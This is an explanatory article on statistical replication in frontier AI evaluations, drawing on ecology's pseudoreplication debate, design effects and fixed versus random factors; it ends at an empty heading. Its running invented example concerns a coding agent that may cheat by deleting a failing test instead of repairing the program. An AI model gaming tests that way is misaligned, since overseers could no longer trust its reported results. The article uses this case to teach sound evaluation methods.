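# What Counts as an Independent Replicate in Frontier Model Evaluation

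## Why is the number of scored answers not the sample size?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model, usually a large language model, can do or how it tends to behave. A developer, government institute or outside researcher gives the model a set of questions or tasks, and a grader scores each answer. The published result is an average, such as the share of tasks solved or harmful requests refused. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, these averages inform decisions about whether to release a model and under what safeguards.

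The uncertainty of an average from a limited test depends on the number of replicates, which are units that each add independent evidence about the claim at issue. Language models answer quickly and cheaply, so a tester can collect thousands of scored answers from a few dozen questions. The number of answers is then a poor guide to the number of replicates.

Suppose a laboratory writes 40 scenarios in which a coding agent (a model that works through a task with software tools) could cheat, for instance by deleting a failing test instead of repairing the program. The laboratory runs one trained model 25 times on each scenario, always with the same wording, and a second language model grades each attempt as honest or not. Of the 1,000 scored answers, 700 are honest. The laboratory publishes a score of 70%, plus or minus 2.8 percentage points, and calculates that error bar by treating the 1,000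 answers as independent pieces of evidence. The 70% may be fine, but the error bar is almost certainly too small.

### The layers of an evaluation

Each of the 1,000 scores depends on several things that could have been otherwise.

| Layer | What could have been different | Number in the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The question, task or scenario | 40 |
| Wording | The phrasing of the prompt for an item | 1 per item |
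| Run | The answer the model happens to give on one attempt | 25 per item |
| Grader | The person, program or language model that scores the answer | 1 |
| Trained model | The particular model that came out of training | 1 |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses nearly the same list and adds temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of next word is. Any of these can change a score when the model has not changed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, opens with an imagined case in which the ranking of ten models changes overnight because a colleague used a slightly different prompt template, a different random seed and different annotators. The test items are also a sample. A coding benchmark of 200 problems is one selection from all possible coding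 problems, and another selection would rank the models somewhat differently.

The word "seed" can mean two things. A language model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities it computes, and the sampling seed is the random number that fixes those picks. Changing it gives a new run of the same model. The training seed fixes the model's initial weights (the numbers that training then adjusts) and the order in which the training data arrive. Changing it means training again from the start, which produces a different model that might behave differently on all 40 scenarios. The invented laboratory's 1,000 runs all came from one trained model.

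### Standard error and confidence interval

The standard error of an average measures how much the average would vary if the tester repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh draws. When n independent answers are each scored 0 or 1, and a share p of them score 1, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this figure beside every evaluation score of this kind. With p = 0.7 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average, which here gives 67.2% to 72.8%, the laboratory's published error bar.

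If analysts compute many 95% confidence intervals in valid applications, on average 95% of them will contain the true value. People often misread this as a 95% chance that the true value lies inside a particular interval, an error that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The 95% rate is no longer guaranteed when the assumptions behind the formula fail.

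One of those assumptions concerns the sample size and the score. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, shows that the simple interval performs poorly when observations are few and the share is close to 0 or 1. For a share of 0.88 from 30 observations, the simple interval runs from 0.763 to 0.996, while the more reliable Wilson interval runs from 0.719 to 0.955. The difference would hardly matter with 1,000 truly independent answers and a score of 70%. The problem in the invented evaluation is the assumption that the answers are independent.

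### Independence, clusters and the intraclass correlation

Two scores are independent if seeing one doesn't help someone who already knows the overall average guess the other. Suppose the agent cheats in its first five runs of scenario 7. Anyone would then expect it to cheat in the sixth, because something about the scenario seems to lead this model to cheat. The 25 runs of that scenario form a cluster, a group of measurements that share a source and so tend to agree. Miller warns against computing one pooled standard error over repeated answers to the same questions. Ecologists call the same mistake in field experiments pseudoreplication.

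How much the members of a cluster agree is a matter of degree, and the intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures it. The variance of the scores has two parts. One is between-item variance, σ_b², the variance in the model's expected score from one item to another. The other is run-to-run variance, σ_w², the variance in score when the model attempts the same item again. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total that lies between clusters:

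ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The measure has long been used in medicine, where patients cluster within practices. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, computed it for 112 characteristics of diabetic patients across 73 practices. The median was 0.0185, so for most characteristics, two patients from the same practice were hardly more alike than two from different practices. The highest value, 0.288, was for whether a patient had had a routine kidney test on time, which makes sense because the practice is responsible for ordering the test.

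Repeated runs of a language model tend to agree far more than patients do. Miller considers a hypothetical case in which question difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model never gets right to ones it always does. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the run-to-run variance 1/6, so ρ is one third. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found similar or higher values for real agents on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. Those values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level.

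### The design effect

Once ρ is known, the correction to the error bar takes a few lines of algebra. Let an evaluation have k items with m runs each. The variance of the overall average is

σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

More runs per item shrink the second term only. The first term shrinks only with more items. A tester who treats all km answers as independent uses (σ_b² + σ_w²)/(km) instead. Dividing the correct variance by the naive one gives (mσ_b² + σ_w²)/(σ_b² + σ_w²), which simplifies to

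design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of a mean, and the standard error grows by the square root of that factor. It comes from survey sampling, where interviewers save on travel by questioning several people in one village. Dividing the number of scored answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise mean.

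Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out two small cases for safety tests. With clusters of 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. With clusters of 25 and the same ρ, it is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A thousand answers are worth about 526 independent ones in the first case and about 294 in the second. The invented evaluation has clusters of 25, so even this mild correlation stretches its interval from 2.8 points either way to 5.2. Larger values of ρ do much more:

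| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 67.2% to 72.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 294 | 64.8% to 75.2% |
| 1/3 | 9 | 111 | 61.5% to 78.5% |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 55.8% to 84.2% |

In the top row, every scenario gives the agent the same 70% chance of behaving honestly. Rerunning an old scenario then provides as much information as running a new one, so every answer counts toward the sample size. In the bottom row, the agent is honest in all 25 runs of 28 scenarios and in none of the runs of the other 12. The last 24 runs of each scenario only repeat the first result, so each cluster of 25 answers counts once. Miller describes the corrected standard error as a "sliding scale" between these two extremes.

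Published measurements fall all along that scale. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a store of information that an AI agent writes for itself, used 36 facts with ten runs each. It reports an intraclass correlation of ρ = 0.077 and a design effect of 1.69, very close to Kaur's first case. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, collected 20 answers per prompt and reports ρ = 0.258, so its 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

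*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models 225 scenarios about cultural values, 30 or 50 times each. The temperature was set to 0, where a model almost always takes its most probable next word. The median ρ was 0.985, close to the maximum of 1. Each model produced between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but the median effective sample size was only 227, roughly the number of scenarios. The paper therefore used the scenario as its unit of analysis and reported the repeated runs only as a rate of agreement.

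There is also a limit to how much extra runs can add. The effective size of a single cluster is m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ as m grows. At ρ = 0.1, a scenario can contribute the equivalent of at most ten independent answers, so the 40 invented scenarios could never contribute more than 400, however many times each was run. The higher ρ is, the lower this limit. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models classified the same item ten times. On one benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

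Even a small ρ can greatly increase the standard error when clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials under varying small sample* (2021), which covers medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, gives an example with ρ = 0.01. The standard error grows by a factor of 1.04 with 10 observations per cluster and by a factor of 3.31 with 1,000. Automated runs make clusters of 1,000 easy to produce.

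### What clustering changes

Clustering usually doesn't change the average score. When every item has the same number of runs, the average over all 1,000 answers equals the average of the 40 item averages, and both are 70%. If some items have many more runs than others, the two can differ, because the pooled average gives more weight to the items with more runs. But treating the 1,000 answers as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow, which also distorts any significance test based on it.

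*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* shows that even a small correction for clustering can make a result lose statistical significance. One result was 1.99 uncorrected standard errors from its null value, just past the customary threshold of 1.96. A design effect of 1.69 widens the standard error by a factor of 1.3, which reduces that distance to about 1.5 standard errors. The paper uses this correction as a rule of thumb and bases the decision on a cluster bootstrap, a method that resamples whole clusters from the data many times and records how the result varies. Kaur also cautions that the effective sample size is an approximation for variances, is usually not a whole number, and should not be used in exact formulas that require a count of independent trials.

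Ignoring clusters usually makes intervals too narrow, but not when several models answer the same prompts and the question is which model scores higher. A hard prompt is hard for all of them, so much of its effect cancels in the comparison. *Who Gets Named* therefore applies no design effect to its comparisons between models, since the adjustment would go in the wrong direction.

The calculation so far also covers only two of the five layers, items and runs. The invented evaluation has one wording per item, one grader and one trained model, so its 1,000 answers cannot show how the score would vary across other wordings, graders or training runs. Measuring that variation takes at least two of each. Collecting more answers with the same wordings, grader and model does not help. In Messing's simulations, intervals that leave out the wording and the grader miss the true value more often as the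 number of items grows, because the intervals shrink while the error from those choices does not.

Whether a missing layer matters depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The two need different error bars even when the average is the same.

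## What did ecologists mean by pseudoreplication?

The word "pseudoreplication" comes from a review by Hurlbert (1984), *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, which explains the problem with bags of maple leaves. Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether the leaves decay at a different rate under one metre of lake water than under ten. The ecologist fills sixteen mesh bags with leaves, then puts eight together at one spot on the 1-metre depth contour and the other eight together at one spot on the 10-metre contour. A month later, the ecologist weighs what remains in each bag and runs a significance test on the two sets of eight weights.

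If the test finds a difference, it is probably a real difference between the two spots, but two spots on the same contour might have differed just as much. The ecologist cannot rule this out without measuring how decay varies along a contour. To compare the depths, the ecologist has to spread the bags over several places on each contour. Eight separate places, four pairs, or even two groups of four would work, since each arrangement gives some information about variation from place to place.

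### The definition

A significance test compares an observed difference with an error term, which estimates how much that difference would vary by chance. Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as testing for an effect with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". In the leaf-bag study, the error term came from the variation among bags lying side by side, which is appropriate for comparing two spots but not two depths.

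On this definition, pseudoreplication is a mismatch between a design and an analysis. Eight bags at one spot are a good way to measure decay there, but the ecologist commits pseudoreplication if they report the test as evidence about the whole contour.

Hurlbert separates two kinds of study in which this happens. In a mensurative experiment, the researcher only takes measurements at different places or times. Comparing two depths in a lake is mensurative, because the researcher can't choose which places are deep. In a manipulative experiment, the researcher decides which unit gets which treatment, and could do so at random. Comparing oak leaves with maple leaves at a single depth is manipulative, because the researcher chooses where each kind of leaf goes.

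Mensurative studies usually go wrong because the researcher samples a smaller area than the claim covers. Manipulative studies usually go wrong because the researcher treats only one unit per condition, or several that are not independent, and then runs a test that assumes several independent units. The experimental unit is whatever receives the treatment, such as a pond, a plot or a tank. Hurlbert regards the leaf bags as measuring instruments and the places where they lie as the units.

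### Simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication

Simple pseudoreplication is the most common form. A researcher adds a pesticide to one pond, leaves another alone, takes four water samples from each and analyses them as if they came from eight ponds. Temporal pseudoreplication differs only in that the researcher takes the four samples on successive dates and treats the dates as replicates. Successive samples from one pond will resemble each other, so the risk of a spurious effect is very high.

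In sacrificial pseudoreplication, the researcher does replicate the treatment, with two or more ponds or plots in each condition, but then pools their samples before the analysis or counts each sample as a unit. Either way, the analysis sacrifices the information in the data about how much the ponds or plots vary.

Hurlbert illustrates this with invented data on foxes and voles. A researcher marks out four one-hectare plots in a field where foxes hunt and puts fox-proof fences around two of them, chosen at random. A month later the researcher traps voles in all four plots to see whether fox predation affects the voles' sex ratio.

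| Plots | Males | Females | Share male |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 22 | 13 | 63% |
| A2 | 9 | 7 | 56% |
| B1 | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| B2 | 97 | 130 | 43% |
| A1 and A2 pooled | 31 | 20 | 61% |
| B1 and B2 pooled | 112 | 140 | 44% |

The A plots had one treatment and the B plots the other. The researcher checks whether the two plots within each treatment differ significantly. They don't, so the researcher pools each pair and compares 61% with 44% in a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if the proportions were equal. The result is χ² = 3.91 (P < 0.05), and the researcher concludes that foxes affect the sex ratio of voles.

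The whole effect comes from plot B2, which supplied 227 of the 252 voles in its treatment and is the only one of the four plots whose percentage clearly differs from the others. If each plot counts once, the treatment averages are 59.5% and 51.5%. A t test on the four plot percentages gives t = 0.87, well below the 4.30 needed for significance with so few plots. Hurlbert recommends a test of this kind. With two plots per treatment, it has little power to detect a real effect, but its result will not be misleading.

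He has four objections to pooling. Voles from the same plot are not independent evidence about the treatment. Pooling throws away the variation between plots, which is needed to judge whether the treatments differ. It also implicitly changes the experimental unit from the plot to the vole, and it gives the most weight to whichever plot yielded the most animals.

The preliminary check does not make the procedure valid. Two plots in a field are never identical, and a test that finds no difference between them may simply have had too little data to detect one. Twenty years later, Hurlbert's *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* still found at least three textbooks that essentially recommended pooling after such a check.

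The 1984 review also describes an implicit form, in which the researcher runs no significance test. The researcher takes repeated samples from one treated unit and one control, uses them to draw a confidence interval for each, and discusses the gap between the intervals as an effect of the treatment. Hurlbert thought this especially misleading because the graphs look convincing.

### Units that share a tank, a pipe or a room

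Having several units in each treatment doesn't help if something connects them. In Hurlbert's example, eight aquaria stand in a row, four in each of two treatments. The treatments alternate along the bench, as they would in a good design, but the four aquaria in each treatment share one system for heating, aeration or water circulation.

A pathogen that gets into one tank can travel through the pipes to the other three in that treatment, but not to any tank in the other treatment, so a single accident can produce four matching results. Hurlbert considers this layout no better than keeping the two treatments in separate rooms. Either each tank should have its own supply, or all eight should share one.

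Experimental units can be connected by something less visible than a pipe. Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996), in *Pseudoreplication Revisited*, imagine a test of whether a compound in young grass brings female rodents into breeding condition. The researcher puts 20 females in separate cages and adds the compound to the food of ten, chosen at random. Females in breeding condition release airborne chemicals that can induce it in others, so rodents in the same room do not respond independently, despite the separate cages and random assignment. A researcher would have to know this about rodents to see the flaw, because the layout doesn't show it. Heffner and colleagues define a true replicate as the smallest unit to which the researcher independently applies a treatment, and they separately require that the units be independent of each other.

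### Why more samples make it worse

Hurlbert shows that under pseudoreplication, collecting more data makes a study less trustworthy, although more data usually helps. He imagines a field with an average of 51 beetles per square metre and a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, so any significant result is a false positive.

In the flawed design, the researcher divides the field into two halves that look the same but have 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. The researcher sprays one half and counts the beetles in n sample squares from each. In the sound design, the researcher divides the whole field into plots of 4 by 4 metres, picks n of them at random for spraying and n as controls, and counts the beetles in one square metre of each plot. In both designs, the researcher uses a t test with the usual 5% threshold.

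| n per treatment | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, two half-fields | 6% | 9% | 16% | 42% | 88% |
| False positives, random plots | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The standard deviation within each half-field is 8 beetles, so with n samples in each half, the standard error of the difference between the halves is 8 × √(2/n). At n = 3 that is about 6.5 beetles, too large to reliably detect a true difference of 2. At n = 300 it is about 0.65, small enough to detect the same difference. The test correctly detects that the halves differ, but the researcher attributes the difference to the herbicide. When the herbicide is assigned to plots at random, differences between places are part of the error term, so they cannot be mistaken for an effect of the herbicide.

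Hurlbert uses this to distinguish true replication from pseudoreplication. If a researcher compares the two groups before applying any treatment, the chance of a significant difference stays at 5% under true replication with random assignment, regardless of the number of units or samples per unit. Under pseudoreplication, that chance rises towards 100% as the researcher takes more samples.

The criterion also rules out a common defence of experiments with one treated and one control unit, which is that the two did not differ significantly before treatment. The lack of a significant difference shows only that the researchers took too few samples to detect the difference, not that the units started out the same.

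### How common the error was

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who made randomisation central to experimental design, committed this mistake in a potato trial published in 1923, before ecologists named it pseudoreplication. The layout put all the farmyard manure on one half of the land, and Fisher tested for an effect of manure by comparing the halves. When he used the trial as an example in his 1925 textbook, he analysed only the manured half and did not mention the other.

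Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies from 156 papers published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 48 of the studies, or 27%. Many of the others used no inferential statistics, so they could not have contained it. Among the 101 studies that used inferential statistics, the share was 48%. It was 62% for studies of life on the sea floor, 57% for small mammals and 26% for freshwater plankton. Hurlbert calls the sample representative but not random, so these figures are rough.

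Heffner and colleagues repeated the exercise on papers from 1991 and 1992, mostly in the same journals. Of 119 field experiments that used inferential statistics, they counted 14 with pseudoreplication, or 12%. They had first put the figure at 29%, but it fell after they wrote to the researchers and learned that some of the apparent errors were failures to report details of the design or analysis, such as the degrees of freedom, which show how many units an analysis assumed.

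Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) later found a much higher rate in laboratory animal research. For *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, they randomly sampled 200 studies in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the effects in their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% and a correct analysis in only 22%. The other 32% gave too little information to tell, but they suspect that most of those had the error too. Their survey covered a different field and deliberately chose a design with many offspring per treated parent, so the rise from 12% to 46% isn't a trend over time. The result is more surprising because regulators had already published clear guidance on how to count replicates in this design.

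### Three units and three criteria

Lazic and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the fact that "the sample" can refer to three different things.

- The biological unit of interest is the entity that the conclusion is about.
- The experimental unit is the entity that the researcher assigns to a treatment, randomly and independently of the others. The number of experimental units is the sample size.
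- The observational unit is the entity that the researcher measures. Measuring more of them does not increase the sample size.

In a trial that gives each patient either a drug or a placebo and measures that patient's blood pressure once, the patient is the unit of interest, the experimental unit and the observational unit. If a researcher instead gives a drug to pregnant mice and weighs the pups, the pups are the unit of interest and the observational unit, but the experimental unit is the mother. Ten mothers with eight pups each therefore make a sample of 10. In cell culture, researchers often measure and draw conclusions about cells, but the experimental unit is the well or dish that holds them.

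An experimental unit must meet three criteria to count as a genuine replicate. First, the researcher must assign it to its treatment independently of the other units. Second, the researcher must apply the treatment to it independently. If someone accidentally doubles the dose in a water bottle that several mice share, every mouse in that cage gets the same error, whereas a mistake with one injection would affect one mouse. Third, the units must not influence each other. Lazic and colleagues compare units that do to students who copy from one another when the examiner leaves the room. The students' scores become more alike, and anyone who treats them as independent will overstate the precision of the average.

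The pups meet none of the three criteria. A whole litter goes into the same treatment group and receives the drug together through the mother, and the pups compete for her resources in the womb. Switching to the correct analysis afterwards removes the statistical error but may leave very little data. Even with only two animals per litter, it halves the sample size.

A test that meets the three criteria is valid, but it may answer a narrower question than the researcher intended. Suppose a researcher shows a monkey 100 pictures of happy or sad monkeys in random order and records how fast one neuron fires. The 100 trials can be genuine replicates, and the test is valid for that neuron in that monkey. Adding a second monkey brings the total to 200 trials, but the sample size for a claim about monkeys in general is two.

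A researcher who thinks outbred mice are cleverer than inbred ones cannot check this with one strain of each, however many mice they test. The claim is about strains, so the researcher needs several strains of each kind.

Choosing the unit can involve judgement. Results of cell experiments often vary from day to day, so Lazic and colleagues favour repeating the whole procedure on several days and counting each day as one replicate. They acknowledge that opinions differ, but argue that the stricter choice makes the results more believable.

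### The case for unreplicated experiments

Hurlbert's 1984 review accepts that replication may be impossible when the unit is a whole lake or watershed, though critics have often read it as an attack on any experiment without replicates. It describes two unreplicated projects as outstanding. One deforested a watershed at Hubbard Brook in New Hampshire, and the other fertilised entire Canadian lakes. The effects were convincing, and the researchers reported them almost entirely without inferential statistics. Hurlbert objected to misapplied tests, which give tentative conclusions an "unmerited veneer of rigor".

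Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, still thought the concept was harmful. He argued that the scale of an experiment must take priority over replication. Rival theories about predators and vegetation may make the same predictions for a small enclosure but different ones for a landscape, in which case no number of replicated enclosures could distinguish between them. He also argued that a theory about all systems of a certain kind must hold for any one of them, so one treated system and one control are usually an adequate test if the theory predicts a change far larger than normal variation. Other researchers can repeat the experiment elsewhere, and a meta-analysis can later combine the results of these studies to provide the replication.

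Oksanen expresses the uncertainty of such an experiment in a formula. Let p_ε be the probability that sampling and measurement error would produce the observed difference, and p_l the probability that some local factor other than the treatment would. The probability of seeing the difference without any treatment effect is then

p₀ = p_ε + p_l − p_ε p_l

A significance test gives p_ε, but p_l can only be judged from knowledge of the system. If experienced ecologists agree that p_l is close to zero, the test result can be accepted without adjustment.

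The formula is a fair statement of the case, but it depends on p_l, which the data do not provide. With p_ε = 0.01 and p_l = 0.3, p₀ is 0.307. Further samples from the same two lakes can reduce p_ε to almost nothing, but p₀ will never fall below 0.3.

Hurlbert argued in his 2004 reply that if a treatment does nothing and the researcher takes enough measurements from one treated unit and one control unit, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. In half of those cases, the difference will by chance be in the direction the theory predicted. He also doubted that meta-analysis could make up for the noise in the individual studies.

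Oksanen answered in *The devil lies in details* that his predictions concern the size of a change as well as its direction. His group compared vegetation on islands in a large lake, which few predatory mammals could reach, with vegetation on the mainland. Researchers can't randomly assign land to be an island, but the theory predicted that voles on the islands would multiply far beyond mainland levels and destroy the woody plants. A chance difference between sites would be unlikely to cause that. He proposed calling such studies "experimental events" and said readers must judge whether any other explanation is plausible. He accepted that the label pseudoreplication is warranted when researchers present such a contrast as a statistically demonstrated treatment effect.

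By then Oksanen and Hurlbert agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both valued large unreplicated experiments, and both rejected the claim that a test on such data proves a treatment effect. They still disagreed about error bars. Oksanen thought leaving them out was rude to the reader, who needs to know how well the samples represent each site. Hurlbert feared readers would take error bars for evidence about the treatment, and preferred standard deviations, which describe the spread within a unit without suggesting a test.

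### What Hurlbert took back

The opening line of the 1984 abstract defined pseudoreplication as using inferential statistics to test for treatment effects when treatments lack replicates or the replicates are not independent. In his 2004 reply, Hurlbert called the part about missing replicates a simple error and blamed it on writing the abstract in a hurry. By then the error had spread, and Heffner and colleagues had quoted essentially that sentence as the definition. The definition to use is the one in the body of the review, which refers to an inappropriate error term.

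The difference matters because some designs with only one unit per treatment allow a valid test. Suppose a researcher gives each of several plots a different amount of fertiliser and fits a straight line to the yields. The scatter of the yields around the line provides an estimate of error. If the true relationship is curved, the scatter overstates the error, so the test is too conservative.

The other case is a factorial experiment, which crosses two or more factors and applies each combination to a single unit. The researcher can use the interaction between the factors as the error term. The interaction is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. If there is a real interaction, this test will also be conservative. In both designs the error term comes from variation between separately treated units, which the leaf bags at one spot could not provide.

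### The dispute over independence

Schank and Koehnle criticized the idea more fundamentally in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* (2009). They described it as a doctrine that had shaped decisions about manuscripts and research proposals with very little critical analysis, and argued that its core rested on a misunderstanding of statistical independence. In *An Ancient Black Art*, a response to commentators, Koehnle and Schank (2009) argued that measurements of fish in a pond are independent because measuring one fish reveals nothing about the size of the next. They added that averaging the measurements from each tank, as Hurlbert often advised, reduces statistical power.

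Hurlbert (2010), in *Pseudoreplication capstone*, replied that nobody can judge independence without naming a hypothesis. For example, if an ecologist takes random samples of insects from two plots, one of which was treated with a herbicide, the samples are independent for testing whether the plots differ but not for testing whether the herbicide has an effect.

This seems right, and it explains why the fish example is persuasive. Measuring one fish doesn't help predict the size of the next for someone who already knows the average size in that pond, but for someone who knows only the average over all ponds, a large fish suggests that fish in that pond grow large. A researcher making a claim about a treatment applied to ponds is in the second position.

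Hurlbert pointed out that a test on tank averages gives the same result for the treatment as a full analysis that keeps every fish and allows for differences between tanks. Counting each fish as a replicate makes the test more powerful only by assuming that the tanks do not differ. The extra power would be legitimate if that assumption were true, but an experiment with two or three tanks per treatment can rarely show that it is.

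## How does the claim decide what counts as a replicate?

Hurlbert told his critics that nobody can judge independence without naming a hypothesis, and the same is true of AI evaluations. The invented laboratory ran its coding agent 25 times on each of 40 scenarios, which produced 1,000 scores. Those scores could count as 1,000 replicates, 40 or one, depending on what the laboratory wants to claim about the agent. The table lists seven possible claims, from narrow to broad.

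| Claim | What could differ in a fresh test of the claim | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| This model is honest in most runs of scenario 7 | Runs | 25 |
| It is honest in 70% of runs across these 40 scenarios | Runs | 1,000 (25 per scenario) |
| It is honest in 70% of runs across scenarios like these | Scenarios | 40 |
| The score would hold under other wordings | Wordings | 1 per scenario |
| Another grader would arrive at the same score | Graders | 1 |
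| Models trained this way behave like this | Trained models | 1 |
| Language models in general behave like this | Models of different kinds | 1 |

If the agent is honest in 15 of the 25 runs of scenario 7, the Wilson interval for that scenario is 41% to 77%. The other 975 scores don't narrow it unless the analyst assumes something about how similar the scenarios are.

The error bars on an average of 70% depend on whether the claim is about "these 40 scenarios" or "scenarios like these." If the claim is only about the 40 scenarios, a new test would use the same ones and only the runs would differ, so the between-item term drops out of the variance and leaves σ_w²/(km). Both terms stay if the claim covers similar scenarios, because a new test would then use new ones. With an intraclass correlation of one third, the margin is ±2.3 percentage points for the 40 scenarios and ±8.5 points for scenarios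 like them.

The laboratory's published margin of 2.8 points is slightly too wide for the claim about the fixed set, because the formula treats differences between scenarios as random variation even though every scenario gets its 25 runs. The margin is far too narrow for the wider claim.

The laboratory cannot use its data to calculate an error bar for claims about other wordings, graders or trained models. Such claims might still be true, but their support must come from elsewhere, much as Oksanen relied on ecologists' knowledge of the system.

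A claim can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. A laboratory deciding whether to release this agent needs to know how the agent will behave in untested situations. It doesn't need to know about other models the same training could have produced, because it won't release them. A researcher studying the training method needs several trained models, but might be content with a fixed set of scenarios.

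Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, builds a research procedure on this idea. Researchers first state the kind of claim they want to make, and more ambitious claims need more evidence. Someone who uses a language model to sort texts into categories mainly has to show that it sorts them accurately. Someone who says the model has a personality trait also has to show, among other things, that equivalent prompts give similar results. Lin wants researchers to define the unit of analysis at the design stage. That seems wise, since a researcher who chooses it after seeing the results can pick whichever unit makes them significant.

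### Measuring one model and comparing treatments

The invented evaluation is what Hurlbert would call mensurative, so the main danger is that the claim covers more than the laboratory sampled. In manipulative evaluations, the sample size is the number of experimental units, the things the researcher independently assigns to a treatment.

Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task, makes the agent more honest. It runs the same model on all 40 scenarios with the old prompt and with the new one. The laboratory can assign either prompt to each run independently, so the run is the experimental unit. For the claim that the new prompt changes this model's behaviour on these 40 scenarios, the runs are replicates.

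Because the prompt might help a great deal in some scenarios and do harm in others, a laboratory making a claim about scenarios like these should calculate the difference between the two prompts within each scenario and treat the 40 differences as the sample. A broader claim is that instructions of this kind make agents more honest. The laboratory has tried only one such instruction, so it has only one replicate for that claim, just as a comparison of one outbred strain of mice with one inbred strain has only one replicate of each type.

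When a claim compares two training methods, the experimental unit is the training run, because that is what the researcher applies the method to. All of the resulting model's answers share that run, just as all the pups in a litter share exposure to a drug given to their mother. Training one model per method therefore gives a sample size of one per method, however many questions each model answers.

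### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians describe the choice between narrow and broad claims in terms of fixed and random factors. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni defines a factor as fixed if changing it would mean the next study was about something else. A factor is random if its values are a sample from a larger population and researchers could swap them for others without changing the research question.

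Yarkoni's example is the Stroop task, which compares how quickly people respond when a colour word and its ink colour match and when they conflict. Whether they match is a fixed factor, because there is no Stroop experiment without that comparison. Participants are a random factor, because researchers aren't interested in the particular people who came to the laboratory. Yarkoni simulated 20 such experiments, each with 20 new participants and 200 trials per participant. When the analysis ignored differences between participants, the 95% interval from any one experiment missed most of the other experiments' estimates.

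Psychologists almost always treat participants as random, but they have been much slower to do the same for the words, pictures and stories they show them. Clark named this error in a 1973 article, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Suppose a researcher compares responses to 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Some nouns are easier than others, and so are some verbs, so one pair of lists may favour nouns and another verbs. If the chosen nouns happen to be easier than the chosen verbs, a test with enough participants will reliably detect that difference. The researcher then reports it as a difference between nouns and verbs in general, which is the same mistake as in Hurlbert's beetle counts.

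The error can be large. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* simulated the two tests then in common use, one for generalising over participants and one for generalising over items. In extreme cases, either test could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. According to Yarkoni, later work suggests that false positive rates in many psychology studies could easily exceed 60%. In theory they approach 100% when a study has very many participants, few stimuli and large differences between stimuli.

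AI evaluations usually have the opposite design, with many items and a single subject, the model. Psychologists would not accept a sample of one person as evidence about people. An evaluator may have good reason to test only one model, because the claim may be about that model, which makes it a fixed factor. But the same data are a sample of one if the evaluator makes a claim about language models in general.

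Yarkoni uses a large study to show the problem with testing only one stimulus. Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated a well-known experiment on verbal overshadowing, the idea that describing a face in words makes it harder to recognise later. They showed more than 2,000 people at 31 sites the same video of the same perpetrator, and reported a robust effect in one of two conditions.

With only one video, the data cannot show how much the effect varies between videos. Leaving videos out of the analysis amounts to assuming that this variance is zero. Yarkoni instead assumed various amounts of variation and recalculated the result. A variance of 0.05 was enough for the 95% interval to include effects in the opposite direction. For comparison, the effect's estimated variance between sites, which all used that one video, was 0.075.

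Evaluators can do the same exercise for a grader. Suppose the invented laboratory has reason to think that equally competent graders would give its agent average scores with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Adding that variance to the variance from scenarios and runs widens the margin from 8.5 points to 13.0. With unlimited scenarios and the same single grader, the margin would still be 9.8 points. The standard deviation of 5 points is an assumption, but if the laboratory leaves graders out of its margin, it implicitly assumes a standard deviation of zero.

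The difficulty with this argument is that one could name factors forever. Yarkoni's list includes the weather and the lighting in the room, and he accepts that some factors are too trivial to model. Each additional random factor also tends to widen the interval. Researchers have to judge which factors could plausibly change the result, and either vary those factors or narrow the claim.

### How the sample came about

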